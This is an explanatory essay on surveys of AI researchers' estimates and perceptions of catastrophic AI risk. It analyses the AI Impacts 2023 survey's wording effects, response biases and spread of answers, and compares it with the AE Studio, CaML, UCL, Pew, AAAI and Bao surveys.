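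The alignment researchers were good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising. They knew that the favourites were testing models for dangerous behaviour and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model, and that theoretical work was less popular. They did worse on broader questions:

- Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did.
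- Most rejected the idea that making AI safer and making it more capable are incompatible goals, but they thought the community accepted it.
- They were more hopeful than they expected one another to be about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

In each case, the researchers thought their colleagues held gloomier or more rigid views than they actually did. The effective altruists made a similar mistake when they rated AI risk 3.84 out of 5 as a promising cause to work on but predicted that others would rate it 4.43. AE Studio points out that the predictions matched the movement's funding better than they matched its members' opinions. If so, people may have been inferring their colleagues' beliefs from the priorities of a few large funders.

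AE Studio likens these errors to the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their view. But on AGI, the researchers underestimated how many colleagues shared their view, which looks more like pluralistic ignorance. This error could affect the wider dispute. If safety researchers overestimate how alarmed their own field is, outsiders who know the field mainly through its most worried members could easily do the same. AE Studio asked each group only about its own community, however, so the survey can't show whether outsiders make this mistake.

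The wording may have produced some of the errors. If every researcher somewhat agrees with a claim and everyone knows it, each of them should strongly agree that the community believes it, and AE Studio's comparison would show an error that nobody made. Such wording can make an opinion look stronger than it is, but it can't make disagreement look like agreement, so it doesn't explain the result on AGI.

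The sample is harder to defend. AE Studio found almost all its respondents by posting on two internet forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offering to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Only about 40% of the alignment researchers had been in the field for two years or more, and newcomers might well know less about their colleagues than long-standing researchers do. But 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, so the sample also included senior people. AE Studio also has a stake in some of the results, because it promotes neglected approaches to alignment and argues that its findings support them. It published the anonymous data so that others could check the results.

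One small test looked at whether a safety researcher could predict colleagues' estimates of the risk itself. In 2017, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance that unsolved technical safety problems will permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) checked this with a similar question. Of the 19 respondents who counted for the prediction, only 11 (58%) gave more than 10%.

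Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017 but accepted that the original prediction now looked doubtful. With only 19 people, chance could also explain part of the error. One respondent erred in the opposite direction, forecasting that the median answer to this question would be 10%. The median was 20%, the same as the respondent's own answer, and the respondent could no longer remember why they had expected everyone else to be less worried.

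### Polls that compare two groups

The newest data come from polls in the summer of 2026. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) write that people they had talked to had "very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands". This is an informal report of the confusion that a second-order survey would measure by asking people to predict each other's answers. The polls compared what two groups thought but did not ask for such predictions, so they did not measure that confusion.

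*What is the alignment community thinking* comes from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings. A panel of 14 researchers privately answered 14 questions on a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). Visitors to the EA Forum then answered the same questions and one more. CaML reports 1,444 votes in all, or just under 100 per question.

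The groups differed most on whether, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than work on existential risks. The panel leaned towards yes, with an average of +1.2, and the community leaned towards no, with an average of −1.2. But the panel's answers had a standard deviation of 3.2, about what it would be if every point on the scale had been equally popular, so the panellists differed from one another more than the two averages did.

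The groups also disagreed about whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide from interpretability tools. In the community, 84% thought they would, while the panel averaged +0.4. Some panellists said it would depend on how developers trained the systems. The difference between the groups might mean that people who know more about a subject are less sure of it, but it might equally reflect who was on the panel.

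The panel is the weakest part of the exercise. A reader, Howie Lempel, counted about five panellists who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, and at least two more unusually focused on suffering. He doubted that anyone would describe close to half of core alignment researchers that way, and CaML accepted the criticism. So the widest gap between panel and community, over s-risks, probably reflects how CaML chose the panel more than any difference between experts and everyone else.

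Some of the disagreement was also about what words meant. The community was most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. CaML noticed that people who said yes tended to compare the attention it gets with the amount of suffering at stake, while people who said no compared it with the attention it gets from the general public. Someone could consistently believe both. One reader told CaML that their answers to several questions could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Another changed an answer a good deal after a comment explained what the question meant. If people misread a question, they will have even more trouble guessing how their colleagues read it.

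### A survey that would answer the question

No survey since 2022 appears to have had AI experts predict one another's estimates of the risk. To explain why those estimates differ so much, Field asked experts about their own beliefs and knowledge. The closest precedent is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organisers rewarded participants partly for guessing what other participants would guess, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls this method reciprocal scoring and recommends it for improving forecasts. Organisers can check guesses about other forecasters within days, without waiting until 2100 to find out who was right about extinction.

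The participants' guesses about one another's views would be a useful first measurement of what experts think their colleagues believe. They would probably be more accurate than most experts' guesses, though, because the participants had spent the tournament reading and answering each other's arguments, while most machine learning researchers have never debated existential risk at length with a superforecaster.

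A proper survey would start with a better sample. Instead of just posting a link, the organisers could draw names at random from lists of conference authors, safety researchers and staff at AI companies, then follow up with the people who didn't reply. About 200 answers from each group would be enough to estimate the share holding any given view to within roughly 7 percentage points, provided the people who answered resembled those who didn't. The organisers should also tell respondents whom they are surveying, so that nobody assumes the answers come mainly from industry engineers when most come from universities.

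Respondents would give their own probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. For each group, they would also distribute 20 tokens across probability brackets to show how they think its members answered. The brackets could be: below 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10%, 10–50% and above 50%. Respondents should also do this for their own group, because AE Studio's results suggest that people can be wrong about their own side. Suppose 8 in 20 machine learning researchers give less than 1%, but safety researchers guess 15 in 20. The safety researchers would have greatly exaggerated how dismissive the other group is. If they guessed 3 in 20, they would have missed a real disagreement.

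To limit egocentric bias, half the respondents should guess their colleagues' estimates before giving their own. A difference between the two halves' guesses would show how much people rely on their own view.

The organisers should also publish each person's error, because the average guess can be accurate even when individual guesses are far off. A useful baseline would be the error of someone who puts four tokens in every bracket, since experts who can't beat it don't know what their colleagues think.

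Finally, the survey should run every year. Experts' views can change faster than their reputations, so a researcher may know what colleagues believed three years ago but not what they believe now. If guesses made in 2027 matched an earlier year's answers better than the 2027 answers, the main problem would be old information. Publishing new results would correct that much more easily than a hostile picture of the other side.

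## How far apart are researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe?

The most detailed evidence on experts' estimates comes from Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran the survey in October 2023, emailing everyone it could find who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025.

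The figures are dated. In 2022, researchers as a group gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2060. Only a year later, they gave the same chance by 2047. AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers newer forecasts, which a panel made in May and June 2026. The 2023 survey is still useful for studying why answers differ, because Grace and colleagues asked about the same things in several ways and assigned the versions at random.

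### What the researchers answered

Everyone who finished the survey answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they assumed that machines would one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". They divided 100% probability among five possible effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it 10% or more.

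Later, each respondent answered one of three more direct questions. All three began "What probability do you put on" and described the outcome as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table shows how the rest of the wording differed, with figures from Grace and colleagues.

| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half | Share giving 10% or more |
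|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing" the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" the outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points | 51% |
| "future AI advances causing" the outcome "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points | 41% |

These widths don't give the quartiles, the values at the ends of the middle half, but they allow a rough estimate. For the question about AI advances with no time limit, the lower quartile must lie between 0% and the median of 5%, so the upper quartile, 19 points higher, must lie between 19% and 24%. People usually answer in round numbers, so the most likely pair is 1% and 20%. By the same reasoning, the quartiles are probably 1% and 30% for the question about losing control, and 0.1% and 20% for the question with the 100-year limit.

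On the question with no time limit, about a quarter of researchers gave an estimate of 1% or less and about a quarter gave 20% or more. Those two values are 19 percentage points apart, and the higher is 20 times the lower.

### One long tail

The answers cluster on a few round numbers, a pattern statisticians call heaping. The median on the question with no time limit is 5%, so at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less. Another 47% gave 10% or more. That leaves at most about 3% who gave an answer in between, such as 7%.

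Because answers cluster at round numbers, the median is a poor guide to small differences. Of the 661 researchers who answered the question about losing control, 51% gave at least 10%, compared with 47% of the others. Their median was 10%, twice the others' 5%, but it would probably have been 5% too if about ten of them had answered 5% instead of 10%.

When many answers cluster at one value, the median can also stay the same while other answers change. On the question with five outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

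A rough test using the published figures suggests that the researchers' answers form one cluster near zero with a long tail, rather than two camps, and that people in the tail disagree with one another as much as they disagree with those near zero. If the quartiles are 1% and 20%, the most worried quarter must average between about 40% and 54% for the overall mean to be 16.2%. The standard deviation for the whole group is 23 points, which would be hard to reach if everyone in that quarter said about 50%. With middling values for the other three quarters, the standard deviation within the most worried quarter is about 25 points, roughly what an even spread from 20% to 100% would give. Some people in the tail may also have said 50% because they had no idea.

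On the question with five outcomes, many optimists and pessimists took the opposite extreme seriously. Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. High answers skew the estimates for an extremely good outcome too, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23% in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

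Most of these researchers were unsure what would happen, which is different from disagreeing with one another. If every researcher gave 30% to good outcomes, 30% to bad ones and 40% to something in between, they would all be very uncertain but would agree completely.

### How the wording changes the answers

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent person can't think extinction through loss of control is more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers who answered the narrower question gave a higher mean, 19.4% compared with 16.2%. With groups of this size, random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap (it is about 2.7 standard errors). The narrower question also had the higher mean in 2022, at 20.5% compared with 15.7%. The words "human inability to control" may bring a particular story to mind, and people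 tend to find a story more believable than a bare possibility.

The question with five outcomes produced an error in the other direction. Researchers were told to assume that very capable AI will exist, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction, so if anything, their answers should have been higher than on the direct questions. Instead, the mean was 9%, and only one in ten respondents gave 25% or more. People seem to give a catastrophe a higher probability when it has its own question than when they have to split 100% among it and four other outcomes.

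These differences make it hard to tell whether opinion has changed. Answers to the question with five outcomes suggest that researchers became less worried between 2022 and 2023. Answers to the two direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both years show almost no change, although only 149 and 162 people answered them in 2022. Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey from late 2019, found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in each of the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 survey reworded many of the questions.

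Differences in wording between the three versions of the direct question nevertheless account for less than 1% of the variance in the pooled answers. The versions' means differ by at most 5 points, while the standard deviation among people who answered the same version was between 22 and 26 points.

### Forecasts that move by decades

Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every job. Half of each group gave the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it happens within certain numbers of years.

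Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The table shows the median and the 15th and 85th percentiles.

| What researchers estimated | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do every task | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do every job | 20 | 70 | 200 |
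| Chance that machines can do every task within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance that machines can do every job within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

Researchers who gave years typically said there would be a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task in 20 years. Those who gave probabilities typically put the chance at only 30% by then, and their median did not reach 50% until 40 years. Forecasts for particular jobs also differ by format. Among researchers who gave probabilities, the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2043 that machines could replace shop assistants. About 85% of those who gave years put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier, so the same forecast would be unusually cautious in that group.

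The gap between tasks and jobs is even larger. When Grace and colleagues combined both question formats, the group forecast a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every job by 2116. A job is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a difference of opinion.

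Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest some possibilities. Researchers were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the question about tasks. The question about jobs followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and one about which job would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's job may think of obstacles they might not consider when asked about "every task".

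The wording can even split researchers into two camps. When Adamczewski worked out what each researcher's answers implied for 2080 and 2100, the forecasts for jobs formed large clusters near 0% and 100%, and he calls opinion on this question "extremely polarised". The forecasts for tasks never split as sharply. Part of the split may also come from the calculation, which fits a curve to each person's answers. If researchers' expected dates are spread widely around a single peak near 2090, but each researcher is fairly sure of their own date, about half of the curves will be near 0% in 2090 and half near 100%.

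Survey results can therefore count unstable opinions as disagreement. Suppose two researchers have the same vague sense that full automation is some way off. One is asked about tasks and gives a 30% chance within 20 years, while the other is asked about jobs and gives 2%. Pooling their answers would show a 28-point gap between two people who hold the same view. Adamczewski pools the answers about tasks and jobs because he thinks readers need a single result. In the pooled figures, the middle half of researchers give between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. He acknowledges that some of this range comes from the wording, and that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

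But wording doesn't explain the whole range. Among researchers who all estimated the chance that within 20 years machines will be able to do every task, the middle 70% of answers still ran from 4% to 75%.

Separate results for tasks and jobs also let people choose the one they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either forecast. Six of those gave only the forecast for tasks, the one that makes AI seem closer. If one person quotes 2047 and another quotes 2116, it could look as if two groups of experts disagree, even though both dates come from the same survey.

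### Do people mean 5% when they write 5%?

Very small probabilities are even more sensitive to the format of the question. Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute showed this in 2023 with college graduates who were not AI experts. One version of their question gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, the answers were almost a million times lower than in the other version. A millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

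No disagreement between AI experts in the surveys is nearly that large. But the experiment changed both the format and the examples, and the examples may have affected people as much as the format did. Seeing an example of 1 in 300,000 may simply have led people to think the right answer was a very small probability.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that the effect undermines her results. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but thinks they have to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for tiny probabilities. She adds that people who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of people who hadn't. If a few examples of rare events were enough to make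 estimates fall sharply, people who had spent longer on the question should already have lowered theirs.

These are good reasons to think that the researchers' median wouldn't fall by a factor of a million. They are less convincing if people have no number in mind until the question suggests a scale. In that case, the question helped produce both the 5% and the 1 in 20 million, and nobody is rounding a tiny belief up to 5%. Researchers who work with probabilities every day are probably less easily swayed than the college graduates were, but Karger and colleagues did not test them.

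Grace also says she wouldn't be surprised if many of the answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. As she points out, this would make no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. It would also barely change the spread in percentage points, but it could enormously change the ratio between high and low estimates. If the lower quartile is 1% and the upper quartile is 20%, they differ by a factor of 20, but if the people who answered 1% meant 0.001%, the factor is 20,000. If the lower estimate is exactly 0%, the ratio is undefined.

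### Who answered and who paid

Critics have also questioned who took part. AI Impacts emailed 18,459 people at working addresses, and 15% replied. Without other evidence about those who didn't reply, the share of the field that gives at least a 10% chance to extinction or disempowerment could be anywhere from 7% (if they would all have answered 0%) to 92% (if they would all have answered 10% or more).

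Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size, and that a similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. The missing 85% could still skew the results, but Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Neither difference is likely to have changed the results much, since the median on the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia, and only about one in ten of those invited were women. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, and researchers who had studied there gave a higher median (10%), so a more balanced sample might have produced slightly higher estimates.

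Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys probably attract "more junior people", who have fewer emails to answer. She was partly right, because researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. But 59% of the highly cited researchers who responded gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The figure was somewhat lower, at 48%, among respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

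A more obvious worry is that people who fear AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offering each respondent $50. Few people quit after seeing the questions, since 95% of those who answered any of them finished the survey. Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents had no obvious reason to join a survey to sound an alarm.

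That evidence shows that committed worriers didn't inflate the median, but it can't show how many sceptics refused to take part. One who refused was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined because many of them seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024 AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent what they thought such research would lead to. Grace takes this as a hint that opinions like Dietterich's might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks even that is unlikely.

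Suppose it is true and all of these people would have answered 0%. They would be about 8.5% of everyone AI Impacts reached. If the other non-respondents resembled the people who answered, the median for the whole field would be at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which Grace reports is still 5%. The share giving 10% or more on the question with no time limit would fall from 47% to about 43%. So a boycott of that size would hardly affect the main results, but it would hide a large share of the researchers who see no risk at all, making experts look less divided than they are.

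*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports estimates from a strongly self-selected group, people who came to an event at Harvard University to hear about AI risk. Before the event began, they answered an adapted version of the question, and their median answer was in the 40–60% bracket, far above the researchers' 5%. Self-selection is only one possible cause of the gap, because the audience also differed from the researchers in expertise, answered in brackets and was surveyed more than two years later. Still, if people like them had dominated the AI Impacts survey, its median would very likely have been higher than 5%.

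The survey's sponsors, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have drawn criticism too. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has also received funding from other backers of effective altruism, some of which had supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money pays respondents to reduce bias. It would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing a survey's bias and then bias it deliberately.

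This is a better answer to a charge of dishonesty than to a complaint about priorities. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, says that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk because it comes at the expense of other issues. A sponsor can encourage that focus without changing any answers, by paying for a survey that asks about extinction. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers share the concern. The sponsors may well have affected which disagreement AI Impacts measured, but there is no sign that they affected its size.

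Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He objects that the questions never specify how AI would cause extinction, what the AI could do or when it would exist. Dietterich objects that some questions assume machines will one day outperform people at everything. That assumption appears in the question with five outcomes but not in the three direct ones. The five-outcome question had a lower mean answer than the direct ones, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the answers.

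Van Erven's objection is harder to dismiss, and Grace accepts part of it. She acknowledges a weakness in the survey question: nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. Two researchers could therefore expect the same future and still give very different answers, like Alice and Bob with their different definitions of "doom".

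### How much of the spread is disagreement?

The spread in answers to the extinction questions could come from lasting differences in belief, from different readings of the question, or from noise, such as the same person writing 5% one day and 15% another. Noise would have to be very large to explain most of the spread. If noise is independent of people's beliefs, its variance adds to the variance of those beliefs. On the question with no time limit, the standard deviation is 23 points, so the variance is about 530. If half of that variance were noise, the standard deviation of the underlying beliefs would still be about 16 points. If four fifths were noise, it would be about 10 points.

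Finding the true figure requires asking the same people more than once. *Forecasting AI Progress* did this for AI milestones by going back to people who had answered the 2016 survey. A survey could do the same for extinction, preferably after a few weeks, so that respondents have forgotten their first answer but have had little time to change their minds. If the correlation between the two sets of answers were 0.5, about half of the variance would be noise. AI Impacts has also published anonymised data that link each person's answer to a direct question with their answer on "extremely bad" outcomes. A strong correlation between those two answers would be good evidence that researchers hold fairly stable views, even if they can't express them consistently as numbers.

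Differences in how respondents read the question are easier to reduce. A survey could ask separately about the death of all humans and the loss of control over humanity's future, and define each. If the spread of answers shrank on both questions, some of the apparent disagreement in 2023 was about what "disempowerment" means.

Until someone runs these tests, the 2023 spread is best treated as an upper limit on how far apart the respondents' beliefs were in percentage points. A researcher who answered 1% and one who answered 30% to the same question probably did disagree, though perhaps by less than 29 points. The survey provides much less information about two researchers who answered 1% and 0.01%, who might have disagreed by a factor of 100 or expressed the same faint worry with different numbers.

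## Why do some surveys find widespread concern and others almost none?

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, nearly half of the researchers gave extinction or a similar catastrophe at least a 10% chance. The next year, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk. The results don't conflict, because Grace and colleagues asked how likely a catastrophe is, while the UCL team asked for each researcher's biggest worry.

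In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the UCL results. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Of the respondents, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or roughly balance them, and 9% said the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, 28% said the risks were greater.

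The 87% combines the 54% of researchers who saw more benefits than risks with the 33% who saw about as much of each (Tech Brew, 2025). The same data would also support a headline saying that 42% of AI researchers think the risks are at least as great as the benefits. The optimists were not necessarily complacent about the risks. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that researchers think it is more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits.

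### One researcher, two answers

Imagine a researcher called Clara who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. She is also nearly certain that AI-generated lies will damage elections, and thinks they already have. If Grace asks her for the chance of extinction, she gives the median answer, 5%. If O'Donovan asks what worries her most, she says misinformation. She also says that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, because she thinks better medicine and easier work are much more likely than extinction. If every researcher were like Clara, Grace would still find a median of 5%, but O'Donovan would find nobody who worried most about extinction. Like Clara, many of the optimists in the 2023 survey took an extremely bad outcome seriously.

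Grace's 5% is a probability, while O'Donovan's 3% is a share of people, and neither can be worked out from the other. Suppose 97% of physicists put the chance of some disaster at 5% and the other 3% put it at 10%, while 97% of chemists put it at zero and the other 3% put it at 90%. If only the most worried 3% in each field name the disaster as their main worry, the UCL question gives the same result for both, even though the standard deviation of the estimates is less than 1 percentage point among the physicists and about 15 points among the chemists.

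Clara could really believe her 5% and still worry more about misinformation, because people don't worry only about expected deaths. They also worry about what is already happening and what they can do something about. A homeowner can think about a leaking roof every day and rarely think about a fire, and still buy fire insurance. If worry followed expected deaths alone, almost everyone who gave 5% would name extinction. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is 400 million deaths in expectation, and it is hard to see how misinformation could be worse.

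The sceptic is right that the probability someone gives a danger is a poor guide to how much they dwell on it. Even on a generous count, at most 12% of the UCL survey's respondents named anything like losing control of AI as their main worry. If the two surveys reached similar people, most of those who gave catastrophe a 10% chance or more would name a different worry first. Katja Grace acknowledges in AI Impacts' FAQ that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about other issues than about human extinction.

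### What the worries add up to

O'Donovan's team received 3,718 answers to the question about worries and sorted them by hand into 51 categories. Each answer could go into up to three categories. The table shows some of the results.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
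| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

When people can name only one worry, almost every worry looks rare. In this table, about 4% of AI researchers named privacy as their main worry, and existential risk was less than a point behind. Many of the other 96% may still care about privacy. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents to tick harms on a list. Tech Brew reports that 77% ticked misinformation, but only 8.8% named it as their main worry.

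Five of the categories concern very advanced or poorly controlled AI: existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment. Their shares add up to 12%, but one answer could go into several categories, so the share of people who gave such an answer could be from 4% to 12%. There is some evidence that it was near the top of that range. Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and O’Donovan and colleagues say that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them, so those categories overlapped very little. If the five categories overlapped to a similar degree, about 11% of people gave an answer in at least one of them.

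Some of those answers had little to do with catastrophe. One respondent in the "advanced AI" category wrote only "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which barely expresses concern. Some people who worried about alignment may have been thinking of AI in hospitals or courts. But some who worried about malicious use may have been thinking of engineered viruses, although the example O'Donovan and colleagues print comes from someone "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself".

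The ranking also depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. If they had merged the five categories, the combined category might have ranked first in the table. But if they had also merged the four kinds of bad use, that category would have been more than twice as large. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports doing most of the coding and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. Karanam adds that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

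O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. The worry question isn't enough on its own to support that conclusion, and another of their results is evidence against it, since 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. But they didn't define AGI, so some respondents may have had something modest or distant in mind.

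Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though the same people did not necessarily hold both views.

### Surveys about excitement and research goals

Other surveys found optimism or agreement without asking about extinction. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in 2024. Asked about the growing use of AI in daily life, 47% said they were more excited than concerned, 15% were more concerned than excited, and 38% felt both equally. The survey also asked how concerned they were about particular harms, such as inaccurate information and job losses, but not about extinction.

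The harms that worry most people aren't always the ones they put first. Among Pew's experts, 55% were extremely or very concerned about bias and only 25% about job losses. In the UCL answers, jobs came ahead of bias, by 7.1% to 4.5%. The samples differ, but one group could easily produce both results if most of its members cared a good deal about bias, a minority put jobs first, and even fewer put bias first.

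Pew Research Center's overall result also depends on who answered. Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some of them about business, policy or ethics, and warns that the results represent only the people who responded. Of the men, 53% were more excited than concerned, compared with 30% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall share would have been about 42% instead of 47%.

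The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked about research goals in a survey for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). The survey was answered by 475 people, about two thirds of them in academia and a fifth students. O'Donovan and colleagues cite two of the results. 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% gave priority to designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly.

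That is close to a consensus, but only on what researchers should aim for. Someone who gives extinction a 20% chance and someone who finds the idea absurd could both want AI with acceptable risks but disagree about which systems qualify. The doubts about scaling bear on how soon AGI might arrive, but not on how dangerous it would be. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about, and only just over 55% chose reasoning, for example, so the results on AGI may mainly represent the people most interested in it.

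These surveys are also old for such a fast-moving field. Tech Brew points out that the UCL researchers answered before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before giving an answer.

### The people a single scale hides

A third of the UCL researchers and 38% of Pew's experts chose the middle answer. They may expect a great deal of both good and harm from AI, or very little of either. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) provides evidence that many more people in the field expect a great deal of both than very little of either. In March and April 2022, Bao surveyed 2,352 researchers at American institutions who had written AI-related papers.

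Bao asked how likely AI was to have various effects, on a scale from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"), and used eight of them, four benefits and four harms, to sort respondents into groups. The benefits were a stronger economy, better health, greater national security and help against terrorism. The harms, which did not include extinction, were more inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty, and job losses from automation.

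The average rating was 5.0 for benefits and 4.8 for harms. Subtracting the second from the first gives an optimism score of 0.2, which makes the field look almost neutral. But when Bao used a statistical method to group people with similar answers, the largest group, 41% of respondents, thought that both benefits and harms were likely. Bao calls these people ambivalent, which here means expecting a lot of both rather than being undecided. Another 23% expected mainly benefits and 21% expected mainly harms. Only 6% leaned towards expecting little of either, and the other 9% gave middling answers.

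Suppose one researcher rates every benefit and every harm at 6, and another rates them all at 2. Both have an optimism score of zero, yet they disagree about every benefit and harm. Bao found differences of this kind between the ambivalent group and the indifferent group, who expected little benefit or harm. On a five-point scale of concern that AI will worsen racial discrimination, the ambivalent group averaged 3.3 and the indifferent group 2.4. In the ambivalent group, 78% thought citizens should have a say in AI regulation, compared with 61% in the indifferent group.

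In Bao's data, how much harm people expected was almost unrelated to how much benefit they expected, which explained less than 1% of the variation. Combining the two into a single scale would therefore lose information.

Some of the apparent optimists may also be ambivalent. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, had 119 academic AI experts rate possible developments, including an AI that "considers humans as a threat". The experts separately rated how likely, how risky and how useful each development was, and how good or bad it was overall. In the overall ratings, risk counted for only about a third as much as benefit. With those weights, an expert who sees equal risk and benefit in a development will still favour it. Some of the 54% in the UCL survey who saw more benefits than risks may have weighed them this way.

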